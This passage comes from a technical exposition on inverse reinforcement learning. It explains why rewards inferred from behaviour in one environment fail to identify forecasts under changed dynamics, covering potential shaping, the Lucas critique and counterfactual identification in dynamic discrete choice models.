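Bobrin and colleagues use the same idea to fix the averaging method. They add a neural network that takes a short record of states, actions and next states from the current environment and summarises the environment's dynamics in a vector, which they give to the policy as an input. On four-room maze layouts that were not in the training data, this raised the score from 0.15 to 0.40, and to 0.61 when they also kept the policies for different dynamics apart. In a task where an Ant walks in wind from an unseen direction, the return rose from 250 to 550 with the network alone and to 640 with both changes. They did no further training in the new environments.

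Scores were poor when the record was shorter than one episode of 100 steps. Scores improved with more training layouts, up to about 25. A version given a label for each training environment instead of a record scored 0.90 on known four-room layouts and 0.10 on new ones. The experiments covered only a few kinds of change, such as layout, wind and friction, and Bobrin and colleagues warn that the random exploration used to collect the record could fail in more complex environments.

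### Recovering the dynamics from a policy

A policy that can pursue many different goals contains much more information than the courier's. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that one can recover an approximate model of the environment from such a policy alone. The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, sees the state fully, and faces transition probabilities that never change. The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal as an input, along with the history. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, and the agent must achieve every goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. The error in each recovered transition probability P is then at most

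$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a bridge that opens 80 percent of the time, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 6 percentage points of the truth.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose the courier returns to the depot after each delivery and accepts an instruction either to start with the road and then cross the bridge on at most k of ten later attempts, or to start with the bridge and then cross on more than k. An optimal courier's first move shows which outcome is more likely. If the bridge opens 80 percent of the time, the chance of at most 7 crossings is 32 percent and the chance of at most 8 is 62 percent, so the courier starts with the bridge when k is 7 and with the road when k is 8. An observer who sees this switch can infer that about 8 crossings in 10 attempts are typical.

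Watching the courier deliver parcels reveals far less. If an optimal courier always chooses the bridge, an observer who knows the reward can conclude only that the bridge opens at least 44.4 percent of the time. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent that is optimal only for goals one step ahead need not encode any information about the transition probabilities.

The assumptions can be relaxed to some extent. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a model with low average error from agents that failed completely at some goals. Cifuentes extends the theorem to stochastic policies, such as soft-optimal ones, provided that δ is below one half. The extension also covers agents that cannot fully observe the state, but the goals must still refer to the true states, so an agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has.

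The recovered dynamics, though, are those of the training environment. They are useful for IRL, which requires them, but a forecaster still needs to get the new bridge timetable from another source. The theorem also does not show that the agent plans with the model its policy encodes, so the forecaster cannot conclude that the agent will replan when the bridge changes.

Richens and colleagues add that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one. Suppose a red lamp and a raised bridge always appear together. The transition probabilities are the same whether the lamp's circuit raises the bridge or the bridge switches on the lamp, and they are enough to plan any route. If the city removes the lamp, what happens to the bridge depends on which one controlled the other, and an agent can't work that out from the old probabilities.

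### The scope of "cannot"

The claim that a policy cannot predict behaviour under new dynamics holds for a fixed map from states to actions, learned in one environment. Nothing in the map's input reflects the dynamics, so it predicts the same action at the depot whether the bridge opens 80 percent of the time or never. That prediction is right only if the agent's choices stay the same, either through habit or because the new dynamics leave its ranking of actions unchanged, and an observer cannot determine this from the map alone. The claim does not extend to policies that take history as input or to policies fitted across several environments, which can predict well within the range of environments they were trained on.

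An observer who has only the fixed policy and the old dynamics can still try to infer a reward from them, as with the Q-function. But even a soft-optimal agent's choices reveal only the differences between its Q-values.

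## Many rewards explain the same behaviour

The argument's third premise is that an observer can infer an agent's reward from the gaps between its Q-values, at least accurately enough to forecast its behaviour. This is false when the data come from a single environment, even if the data are unlimited and the agent fits the behavioural model exactly.

### Rewards that fit an optimal agent

If the agent is optimal in the ordinary sense, a reward of zero everywhere explains anything it does, because every policy earns zero and is therefore optimal. Any other constant reward also works, provided the environment never ends. Cao and colleagues mention a less trivial reward function, which rewards only the observed action in each state. If that reward is 1 in every state, an agent maximising it would repeat the old actions under any dynamics, since no other behaviour could earn more.

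An observer can rule out the zero reward by assuming, as Skalse and colleagues do, that an optimal agent takes every optimal action at least some of the time. An action the agent never takes must then be strictly worse than the ones it does take, but the observer can't tell how much worse. If the courier always takes the bridge and the observer already knows every other reward, any reward below −1.44 for the road fits the data. If the bridge is later open only 30 percent of the time, a road reward between −4.41 and −1.44 makes the road the better choice, and anything lower makes the bridge better. The true value is −3, so the road is better, but the observer couldn't learn this from the original behaviour, however many mornings they watched.

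Soft optimality resolves this ambiguity. A soft-optimal courier takes the road 16.8 percent of the time, and that frequency measures how much worse the road is. Another ambiguity remains even under soft optimality.

### Potential shaping

People who train learning agents often add extra rewards to guide them, for instance for getting closer to a goal, and the additions can change which behaviour is optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that one kind of addition never does. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and replace the reward with

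$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential shaping. What the agent gains on entering a state cancels what it pays on leaving, so along any path only the potential of the starting state is left:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

(If episodes end, the potential must be zero at the end.) Every policy's value from a given state therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change. The course notes *Reward Shaping* add that the Q-values in a state all shift by that amount too. The gaps between them stay the same, so a soft-optimal agent's action probabilities do too.

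Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, any other change may make a suboptimal policy look optimal unless one knows more about the environment. (For a soft-optimal agent with a fixed temperature even the multiplication matters, because it widens the gaps between Q-values.)

In the two-route example, a potential of x at the halfway point of the left route and zero everywhere else changes the reward for the first step left to −2 + x and the reward for the second to 18 − x. The total is still 16, against 12 for the right route, so the agent still goes left 98.2 percent of the time. An observer can learn that the left route is worth 4 more than the right one, but not how its value divides between the two steps, because the agent has no choice at the halfway point.

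### One free number per state

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards fit a soft-optimal agent, for rewards that depend on the state and action. Their derivation starts from the fact that such an agent takes an action with probability exp((Q − V)/λ), where V is its soft value function. Taking logarithms and writing out Q gives

$$\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') - V(s)$$

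The observer knows π, P, γ and λ, but neither r nor V. So pick any function v of the state, let it stand in for V, and solve for the reward:

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') + v(s)$$

Cao and colleagues prove that, for every choice of v, exactly one reward f has v as its soft value function and π as its soft-optimal policy. Adding γ times the expected next value of v to f gives the Q-value, λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Since the action probabilities sum to 1, the smooth maximum of these Q-values is v(s), so v satisfies the soft Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution, so v is the soft value function of f.

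The courier's true reward corresponds to v = 7.785 at the depot and 10 at the door. Setting v to 0 at the depot and 5 at the door gives a different reward: −3.78 for trying the bridge, −6.28 for taking the road and 5 on arrival. A soft-optimal courier with this reward also tries the bridge 83.2 percent of the time.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward has n × k unknown numbers. The observer sees k probabilities in each state, but they sum to 1, so only n × (k − 1) of them are independent. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one per state. A grid of 36 squares with four moves in each has 144 rewards and 108 independent probabilities, so 36 numbers remain undetermined.

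Any two of these fitting rewards differ by potential shaping, and the potential is the difference between their value functions. Cao and colleagues note that Magnac and Thesmar found nearly the same result in 2002, using a different model of how agents randomise. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a version for continuous states and actions, where the observer also learns nothing about rewards for states the agent has no chance of reaching or actions it has no chance of taking.

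More data makes the estimate of π more precise but does not help identify v. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that the likelihood of the observed actions is exactly flat along the shaping directions, so maximising it does not favour any one of these rewards. Its method imposes an extra condition that selects a single reward, but that reward is not necessarily the agent's. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise gives finite-sample guarantees for a particular reconstruction, while acknowledging that one environment identifies the reward only partially. Villin and colleagues describe the problem using curvature, meaning how strongly the soft-optimal policy responds to a small change in the reward. A few demonstrations are enough where the curvature is large, but no number of trajectories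 can identify the reward along shaping directions, where the curvature is zero.

All this assumes the favourable case, in which the bonus for randomness is entropy and the agent has no side constraints. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give small examples of what happens otherwise. An agent has one state and two actions, with rewards 0 and 2. With an entropy bonus, it takes the better action 88 percent of the time, and the observer can recover the gap of 2. If a quadratic penalty replaces the entropy, the agent always takes the better action, so the observer can't tell whether the worse action's reward is far lower. If a safety rule instead caps the better action at 75 percent, the agent takes it exactly 75 percent of the time, and any gap of 1.10 or more explains its behaviour.

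### A reward that reproduces the clone

The simplest choice of v is zero in every state. The formula then gives

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

This reward fits the training data perfectly, since it is one of the rewards in the theorem. Its soft-optimal policy is also π under any other dynamics. To prove it, take arbitrary new dynamics P′ and guess that the soft value is zero everywhere:

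$$Q(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P'(s' \mid s,a)\cdot 0 = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

$$V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_a \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big) = \lambda \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = 0$$

$$\exp\big((Q(s,a) - V(s))/\lambda\big) = \pi(a \mid s)$$

The new dynamics cancel in the first line, and the second line confirms the guess. The soft Bellman equation has only one solution, so there is no other value function.

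To see this more intuitively, suppose a learner follows some policy ρ. In each state, its expected reward plus its entropy bonus equals −λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of ρ from π, which is zero if the learner copies π and negative otherwise. Copying π in every state is therefore optimal, wherever the learner's actions lead.

In the two-route example, this reward is −0.018 for setting off left, −4.018 for setting off right and 0 for every later step, including the arrival at the goal. (The example does not discount, but the proof still holds because every route ends.) If the left route is closed at its entrance, going left gives a reward of −0.018 and returns the agent to the start, which has a soft value of 0. The forecast probability of going left is therefore e^−0.018, or 98.2 percent, compared with 13.5 percent under the true reward. A model-free learner trained on the recovered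 reward would settle on the same policy as the clone and walk into the barrier just as often.

An observer can thus follow every step of the IRL procedure correctly, from recording the agent to training a fresh learner in the new environment, and still get exactly the same prediction as behavioural cloning would give.

This reward can also arise from existing IRL methods. Cao and colleagues interpret many maximum-entropy IRL methods as implicitly assuming that action probabilities are proportional to exp(f). That amounts to treating the agent's value function v as constant, as if the agent cared only about the next reward. When v is constant, the reward is again λ log π plus a constant.

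### Why shaping misleads under new dynamics

Ng and colleagues proved that shaping is safe in every environment, so it may seem odd that it causes trouble when the environment changes. The explanation lies in how the observer writes the reward. Their shaping term depends on the next state. In a reward on states and actions, only its average can appear:

$$\gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

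This average contains the old transition probabilities. Under new dynamics P′, the harmless shaping term would have P′ in place of P. The observer who carries the old reward over is therefore using a correctly shaped reward plus an error of

$$\gamma \sum_{s'} \big[P(s' \mid s,a) - P'(s' \mid s,a)\big]\,\Phi(s')$$

The error is zero wherever the transitions have stayed the same, and elsewhere it acts as a bonus or penalty that is not part of the agent's true reward.

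For the log-policy reward, the potential is the agent's own value function, so the error equals the future value that the agent loses because of the change. The reward adds this value back. When the bridge goes from opening 80 percent of the time to 30 percent, the error for trying it is 0.9 × 0.5 × (10 − 7.785), or about 1.00. This added reward offsets the worse odds, so the predicted chance that the courier tries the bridge stays at 83.2 percent. Under the true reward, a soft-optimal courier would try it only 47 percent of the time.

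Other potentials give other forecasts. With the left route blocked at its entrance, the probability of going left is e to the power of whatever reward the observer has assigned to the first step, so long as that reward is negative. The potential x at the halfway point moves reward between the two steps:

| Potential x | First step left | Second step | Left, in training | Left, with the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
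| −2.61 | −4.61 | 20.61 | 98.2% | 1% |
| 0 (true reward) | −2 | 18 | 98.2% | 13.5% |
| 1.31 | −0.69 | 16.69 | 98.2% | 50% |
| 1.98 | −0.02 | 16.02 | 98.2% | 98% |

In training, the agent could not take the first step left without also taking the second. How the 16 is divided therefore matters only once the barrier separates the two steps. An observer can fit the data perfectly and still get any forecast between 0 and 100 percent by choosing x.

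The recovered reward can even be the true one with its sign reversed. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) describes an agent that gets a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the training environment, the next state is state 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. Because its choices make no difference, the agent picks its two actions equally often. A reward of −1 in state 1 explains this behaviour just as well. In a new environment, one action lets the agent stay in state 1 and the other takes it away. With a discount factor of 0.9, the soft-optimal agent chooses to stay 66 percent of the time under the true reward and 36 percent under the reversed one.

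### Rewards that depend on the next state

An observer could avoid the error by defining the shaping term on transitions, as Ng and colleagues did. At the barrier the agent goes from the start back to the start, so the potentials cancel, leaving the true reward of −2 for the step. But this helps only if the observer knows which part of the recovered reward is shaping. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on the next state, a soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational policy determines them only up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which changes the rewards for individual next states but not their average.

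The courier's two bonuses showed what redistribution can do to a forecast. The general result, their transfer lemma, has a short proof, which treats each state and action separately. Let p be the list of old probabilities of the next states, q the list of new ones, R the list of true rewards, R′ the list of rewards to construct and L any number chosen as the new average. Two equations have to hold:

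$$p \cdot R' = p \cdot R \qquad\text{and}\qquad q \cdot R' = L$$

The first equation keeps the average in training unchanged, so the change to the reward does not show in the behaviour there. The second sets the average in the new environment to L. Both p and q sum to 1, so if they differ, neither is a multiple of the other. Two such equations therefore always have a solution. Repeating this wherever the transitions have changed completes the misleading reward.

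The lemma assumes that the reward can depend on the next state in any way and can be of any size. It applies to every kind of behaviour that depends on the reward only through averages over next states, including optimal, Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal policies. But it proves only that a misleading reward exists, not that an IRL algorithm would choose it.

Skalse and Abate illustrate the lemma with a slippery grid that wraps around at the edges. An agent that tries to move right goes straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right with equal probability, and the other moves slip in the same way. One reward gives 1 for any rightward outcome and −1 for any leftward one. The other gives −1 for a move straight right and 3 and 1 for the two diagonals, with the signs reversed on the left. Both average 1 for trying to go right and −1 for trying to go left, so they produce identical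 behaviour. When the floor is no longer slippery, every move goes straight, so an agent with the first reward heads right and an agent with the second heads left.

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where the rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, the maximum. They show that, for any observed behaviour, the rewards that fit it include pairs whose distance in the new environment is arbitrarily close to 1, even if the dynamics have changed for only one state and action.

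This result is less serious than it sounds, because the proof allows rewards of unlimited size. Suppose the bridge goes from opening 80 percent of the time to 79. An average bonus of 8 would become −8 only if the bonus for crossing were 328 and the penalty for finding the bridge up were 1,272. If no bonus or penalty could exceed 20, the new average would lie between 7.65 and 8.15. The result therefore rules out a general guarantee, but when the change is small, an observer with some idea of how large the rewards can be is at less risk of error than the result implies.

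The discount factor causes the same kind of problem. Suppose an agent can go from A to C directly or by way of B. Raising the reward for A to B by γX and lowering the reward for B to C by X does not change the detour's value for an agent that discounts by γ. For an agent that discounts by γ′ instead, the detour's value rises by (γ − γ′)X, which is 10 if γ is 0.9, γ′ is 0.8 and X is 100. Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen in any environment where the agent's actions affect where it goes.

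### Identification up to a constant

Restricting the reward to states and actions removes the redistribution but leaves the shaping. For such rewards, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) say that IRL generalises to a set of dynamics if all the rewards that fit the training data lead to the same behaviour under each of those dynamics. The true reward is among those that fit, so an agent that re-optimises would also behave this way, and a forecaster could use any of the fitting rewards to predict its behaviour.

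Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that IRL generalises to all dynamics in a neighbourhood of the training dynamics if and only if the data identify the reward up to a constant, meaning that any two rewards that fit the data differ by the same number everywhere. The neighbourhood can be arbitrarily small, so the requirement is no weaker for a forecast limited to slight changes in the dynamics, if the forecast must cover all such changes. Their follow-up paper restates the condition for any full-dimensional set of dynamics, meaning a set within which every transition probability can be varied a little.

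The theorem assumes that the agent is optimal for at least one of the rewards the observer considers, and that its bonus for randomness, like entropy, keeps every action's probability above zero. It also assumes that some policy visits every state while staying strictly within any side constraints. If there are side constraints, the forecasts must hold at every constraint level, including with no constraints.

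Adding a constant to the reward is harmless because it is the only kind of shaping that adds the same amount under all dynamics. Giving every state the potential −c/(1 − γ) adds c to every reward, and the average of c over next states is c whatever the transition probabilities. A potential that varies between states adds a term whose average depends on those probabilities. The proof shows that there are two sets of dynamics, both as close to the original as required, such that only a constant is harmless under both.

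The theorem assumes that environments go on forever, but when episodes can differ in length, adding a constant to each step's reward can change behaviour. In the two-route example, adding 1 to the reward for each step but nothing after the goal makes the left route worth 18 and the right route 16, so the agent would go left 88 percent of the time instead of 98.2 percent. The constant leaves behaviour unchanged in such cases only if the agent keeps receiving it after the episode ends, with discounting to keep the total finite.

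If the observer assumes only that the reward is a function of state and action, watching the agent in one environment cannot meet the requirement unless that environment has a single state. The observations leave one number per state undetermined, and the constant accounts for only one of them. In the 36-square grid, the other 35 remain unknown however long the observer watches the agent there. Determining them requires either restricting the form of the reward, such as letting it depend only on the state, or watching the agent under other dynamics. A forecaster interested in one particular change may need less, since the error vanishes wherever the transitions stay the same.

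## Which predictions the ambiguity leaves intact

A forecaster usually wants to predict the effects of one change, such as a toll, a closed road or a new tax. Rewards that fit the same behaviour can give very different forecasts for some changes and identical forecasts for others. Economists worked out much of the theory of which changes produce differing forecasts and which don't, because governments often ask them how people will respond to untried policies.

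### The Lucas critique

Economists used to evaluate a new tax or spending plan by feeding it into equations fitted to the past behaviour of consumers and firms. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that this method is unsound. The equations describe people's decision rules, which are policies in the sense used so far. A good decision rule depends on what people expect, and a new tax or spending plan changes what they should expect. The plan therefore changes the equations used to evaluate it. Lucas accepted that the equations could still forecast well over short periods.

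One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Earlier researchers had estimated how investment responds to its cost and treated any credit as permanent. But governments use such credits to stimulate a weak economy temporarily, and a firm that expects the credit to end has a reason to buy now. Lucas calculated the effect of a credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one. Switching it on raises the capital that firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the standard method predicts. For a credit that comes often and never lasts, the ratio is about 7.

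In Lucas's model, firms produce more when prices rise unexpectedly, because each mistakes part of a general rise for higher demand for what it sells. The strength of this response is the product of two numbers. One reflects tastes and technology, such as how easily firms can store goods, and Lucas expected it to be fairly stable. The other depends on how erratic the general price level has been, which government policy affects. A forecaster who has estimated only the product, and not the two numbers separately, cannot tell how a new policy will change the response.

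Blinder (1983), in *A Skeptical Note on the New Econometrics*, writes that some economists' remedy was to estimate the parameters of taste and technology that underlie supply and demand. This is the argument for learning rewards, applied to an economy. It has the same weakness in its second premise. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, noted that economists had made relatively little effort to test how much the critique matters in practice. Lucas added that people's responses are predictable only if they understand the new policy. If a government changes course through a series of unexplained decisions, people learn the new pattern slowly, and a forecaster who knows their preferences still doesn't know what they will believe in the meantime.

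### Dynamic discrete choice models

Economists often use dynamic discrete choice models to recover preferences from individual decisions. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice Structural Models* lists early applications to fertility, occupational choice, patent renewal and machine replacement. The machine replacement application is John Rust's 1987 study of bus engines. In each period, a manager sees a bus's mileage and either keeps the engine, at an operating cost that depends on the mileage, or pays to replace it, which resets the mileage.

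The manager does not always make the same choice at the same mileage. To account for this, the model adds a random shock to the payoff of each action, which the manager sees but the researcher does not. For example, a mechanic might be free that week. The manager then chooses the action with the highest total of payoff, shock and discounted future value. If the shocks are independent and follow a type I extreme value distribution, the probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of that total without the shock.

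That is the formula for a soft-optimal agent at temperature 1. The value functions match too, because the shock that comes with the chosen action equals, on average, the entropy of the choice plus a constant. The two models describe the agent differently, since Rust's manager never randomises and only seems to because the researcher cannot see the shocks. But they give the same choice probabilities for the same rewards, so results about one apply to the other.

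The ambiguity in the reward therefore applies to both. Rust (1994) showed in *Structural estimation of Markov decision processes* that many payoff functions can explain the same choices, and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) determined that one number per state remains free. Researchers usually make enough extra assumptions to leave a single payoff function. In the bus study, Rust assumed that replacing an engine costs the same at any mileage and that a bus with zero mileage has no operating cost. The first assumption would be wrong if the old engine had a resale value that fell with mileage.

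### What cancels

In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (2021), Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues ask whether all the rewards that fit the data give the same forecast for a given change in the environment. If they do, economists call the forecast identified, even though the reward is not.

Pick one action J as a reference and write r_J for the list of its rewards in every state. For any other action a, the rewards must then be

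$$r_a = A_a\, r_J + b_a$$

$$A_a = (I-\gamma P_a)(I-\gamma P_J)^{-1}, \qquad b_a = \lambda\big(\log \pi_a - A_a \log \pi_J\big)$$

Here P_a is the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, I is the identity matrix, and π_a lists the probability of choosing a in each state. The formula follows from the soft Bellman equation, λ log π_a = r_a + γP_aV − V. Solving the equation for action J gives V in terms of r_J, and substituting this V into the equation for action a gives r_a. An observer can compute A_a and b_a from the dynamics and the observed choices, so r_J is the only unknown.

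The total discounted reward from choosing a forever is (I − γP_a)⁻¹r_a. Rearranging the formula shows that the data determine the gap between choosing a forever and choosing J forever, but neither total. For the courier, always trying the bridge is worth 7.56 and always taking the road is worth 6, a gap of 1.56. One of the wrong rewards that fit the courier's behaviour gave −3.78 for trying the bridge, −6.28 for taking the road and 5 on arrival. Under that reward the totals are −0.22 and −1.78, again a gap of 1.56.

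Now suppose someone adds known amounts g to the rewards and leaves the dynamics alone. The new choice probabilities π̃ must satisfy the same formula with the new rewards:

$$r_a + g_a = A_a\,(r_J + g_J) + \lambda\big(\log \tilde\pi_a - A_a \log \tilde\pi_J\big)$$

Subtracting the original formula removes the unknown rewards:

$$g_a - A_a\, g_J = \lambda\big(\log \tilde\pi_a - \log \pi_a\big) - \lambda A_a\big(\log \tilde\pi_J - \log \pi_J\big)$$

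Everything here is known except π̃, so every reward that fits the data leads to the same forecast.

If the transitions change instead, A_a becomes a different matrix Ã_a, and the same subtraction gives

$$(A_a - \tilde A_a)\, r_J = \lambda\big(\log \tilde\pi_a - \log \pi_a\big) - \lambda\big(\tilde A_a \log \tilde\pi_J - A_a \log \pi_J\big)$$

The unknown r_J remains, so without further assumptions about the reward, the forecast is identified only if Ã_a equals A_a for every action. This condition holds if actions don't affect the next state either before or after the change, but it is demanding otherwise.

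To illustrate the difference, the table gives the forecast probability that the courier tries the bridge at temperature 1, under the true reward and under the wrong reward that fits equally well.

| Change | True reward | Wrong reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| A toll of 1 for each attempt | 61.1% | 61.1% |
| The cost of an attempt doubles | 61.1% | 7.7% |
| The bridge opens 30% of the time | 47.0% | 15.9% |

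The toll and the doubling have the same effect on the real courier, whose attempts cost 1. But an observer who believes an attempt costs 3.78 will think doubling adds 3.78.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues built on several earlier results. Aguirregabiria proved in 2010 that the ambiguity does not affect forecasts when a known amount is added to the reward, provided the agent has two options and a limited number of periods. In 2014, Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, and separately Norets and Tang, extended this to problems without a final period and showed that the ambiguity generally does affect forecasts when transitions change. Arcidiacono and Miller (2020) extended both findings to more than two options and to environments that change over time.

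The 2021 paper adds a test that researchers can apply to almost any change, using the estimated transition probabilities. It also proves that three kinds of change to the reward are safe whatever those probabilities are: adding known amounts, multiplying every reward by the same number, and adding the same number to every reward. Rust had used his bus model to predict how often the manager would replace engines at different replacement costs. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that this forecast fails the test if the costs rise by a percentage, though it would pass if they rose by a known number of dollars.

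Predicting behaviour can also be easier than predicting how well off the agent will be, because predicting the change in the agent's value requires a condition beyond the one for behaviour. Known additions satisfy both conditions.

### Closed roads and removed options

Removing one of the agent's actions also leaves the forecast identified, provided the transitions for the remaining actions stay the same. The matrices A_a for those actions are then unchanged, so the unknown part cancels as before. Equivalently, the potential-shaping terms are still correct for every action the agent can take.

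How the forecaster describes a closed road therefore matters. Suppose the two-route example has a third route of 3 steps with no stream to cross. The left, middle and right routes are worth 16, 14 and 12, and the agent takes them 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 percent of the time. If the city closes the left route and the agent no longer considers it, the forecast is 88.1 percent for the middle route and 11.9 percent for the right. An observer can calculate this forecast from the old choice probabilities alone, so every reward that fits those probabilities gives the same forecast.

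If the agent can still set off left and be turned back by a barrier, the action remains but its transition has changed, so the rewards that fit the training data again give different forecasts. Treating the road as a removed option avoids this problem. That is reasonable if the agent will read and believe a closure sign at the start, but not if it discovers the barrier by walking into it.

Removing an action may also remove states. If no firm can enter a market, for instance, the state "active last year" eventually disappears. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that the forecast is still identified in a common case, where one part of the state records the previous action and the other part evolves regardless of what the agent does. The effect of adding an action is much harder to forecast, because the forecast is identified only if the new action's reward is a suitable weighted combination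 of the existing ones plus a known amount, and its transitions fit the same combination.

### A subsidy for entering a market

Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate the theory with a simulated firm that decides each period whether to be active in a market. Demand can be high, medium or low. The firm pays an entry cost of 9 and a fixed cost of 5.5 in each later period it remains active, and it receives a scrap value of 10 when it leaves. The researcher knows the firm's choice probabilities, the transition probabilities for demand and the profit before these costs.

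Data on fixed costs and scrap values are rare, so researchers commonly set one of them to zero. Under either assumption, the model reproduces the firm's choices exactly. The last two columns show the predicted chance that an inactive firm enters when demand is low. Without a subsidy, this chance is 73.0 percent.

| Model | Scrap value | Entry cost | Fixed cost | Entry with a subsidy of 0.9 | Entry with 10% off the entry cost |
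|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 10 | 9 | 5.5 | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Scrap value set to 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 6 | 80.3% | 72.5% |
| Fixed cost set to 0 | 120 | 113.5 | 0 | 80.3% | 99.8% |

The three models differ by potential shaping. With a discount factor of 0.95, giving the state of having been active a potential of 10 turns the first model into the second, and a potential of −110 turns it into the third. A subsidy of 0.9 adds the same known amount in each model, so all three predict the same effect. Their predictions differ for a 10 percent subsidy because each model has a different entry cost. In the second model the entry cost is negative, so the firm receives 0.5 for entering, and the subsidy reduces this payment to 0.45. The second model therefore wrongly predicts that the subsidy will act as a tax.

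The errors are larger still for the firm's value. For an inactive firm facing low demand, the percentage subsidy raises the value by 5.5 in the true model and by 89.8 in the model without fixed costs, but lowers it by 0.3 in the model without scrap values. The same problem arises when a researcher simulates giving firms in one market the entry costs of firms in another. In one such simulation, 91 percent of firms entered at low demand in the true model, compared with 82 and 100 percent in the two restricted models.

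### When part of the reward is known

The ambiguity in the reward does not affect one of the forecasts about the firm after a change in transitions. When Kalouptsidi and colleagues made all three levels of demand equally likely in every period, regardless of the current level, all three models predicted that an inactive firm would enter 87 percent of the time. This forecast is identified because the researcher is assumed to know how demand affects profit, and the other costs are assumed not to vary with demand. The only remaining ambiguity is the potential assigned to having been active, and whether the firm will have been active depends on its own choice, whatever happens to demand. The change therefore leaves the shaping terms the same.

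The general version splits the state into a part the agent's actions affect and a part that evolves by itself, such as demand or fuel prices. The reward has an unknown term that depends on the action and the first part, plus an observed quantity, such as crop returns, multiplied by an unknown coefficient. If the second part of the state varies enough, the data identify the coefficient but not the other term. Forecasts are then identified for changes in the observed quantity and in how the second part of the state evolves. Most published studies that forecast the effects of changed transitions have been of this kind, including work on demand volatility in the concrete industry. Kalouptsidi and colleagues conclude that these studies' forecasts are identified if the assumed form of the reward is correct.

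These assumptions would not make the courier's forecast reliable. How often the bridge opens determines where the courier's own action leads, so the change affects the first part of the state. The same is true of the barrier.

### Crops and fertiliser

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also applied the theory to American farmland, using a model that Scott developed in 2013. Each year a field's owner decides whether to plant crops. The reward depends on crop returns and on costs that vary with how long ago the field last had crops. The data cover 515 counties from 2010 to 2013, with two earlier years for 132 of them. Owners plant crops about 85 percent of the time on a field that had them the year before, but only 1.6 percent of the time on a field that has gone without them for two years.

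The researchers estimated the model in two ways. The first followed Scott and assumed that leaving a field without crops has no cost or benefit of its own, whatever the field's history. The second dropped this assumption and used farmland resale prices to measure the owner's value function, V. If the observer knows V, the ambiguity disappears, because the reward can be calculated from V and the choice probabilities.

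The two sets of estimates disagree about the effect of a fallow year. In the first, planting costs an average of $722 an acre after a crop and $2,584 after a fallow year. In most counties, owners are less likely to plant after a fallow year than after a crop. If leaving a field empty costs nothing, only a higher planting cost can explain this. In the second, planting costs $1,229 after a crop and $1,119 after a fallow year, which fits the idea that rest restores the soil. The confidence intervals are wide, but a statistical test rejected the assumption behind the first set.

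Both versions predict that if crop returns stayed 10 percent higher, cropland would eventually grow by roughly 5.7 percent, an elasticity of 0.57. The predictions match because the change in returns affects only the part of the reward that the data identify.

The two versions give opposite predictions about a tax on fertiliser. Land that has rested needs less fertiliser, so the researchers represented the tax as an increase in the cost of planting after a crop, equal to a tenth of the estimated benefit of a fallow year. The version with resale prices predicts a 16 percent fall in cropland. In the other version the estimated benefit is negative, so the tax acts as a subsidy and predicted cropland grows by 32 percent. More data on planting decisions would not show which prediction is right, because the two versions rest on different assumptions about rewards. Resale prices help, but using them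 requires assuming that a field's price equals its value to the owner.

### Bounds on a forecast

When the data do not identify a single forecast, a researcher can report the whole range of forecasts that the data allow. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show how to compute this range. The researcher lists the restrictions on the reward that seem safe, such as that costs are not negative. A computer then searches for the lowest and highest values of the outcome among all rewards that fit the data and satisfy these restrictions. If the outcome is a single number that varies continuously with the reward and the choice probabilities, every value between the two is also possible.

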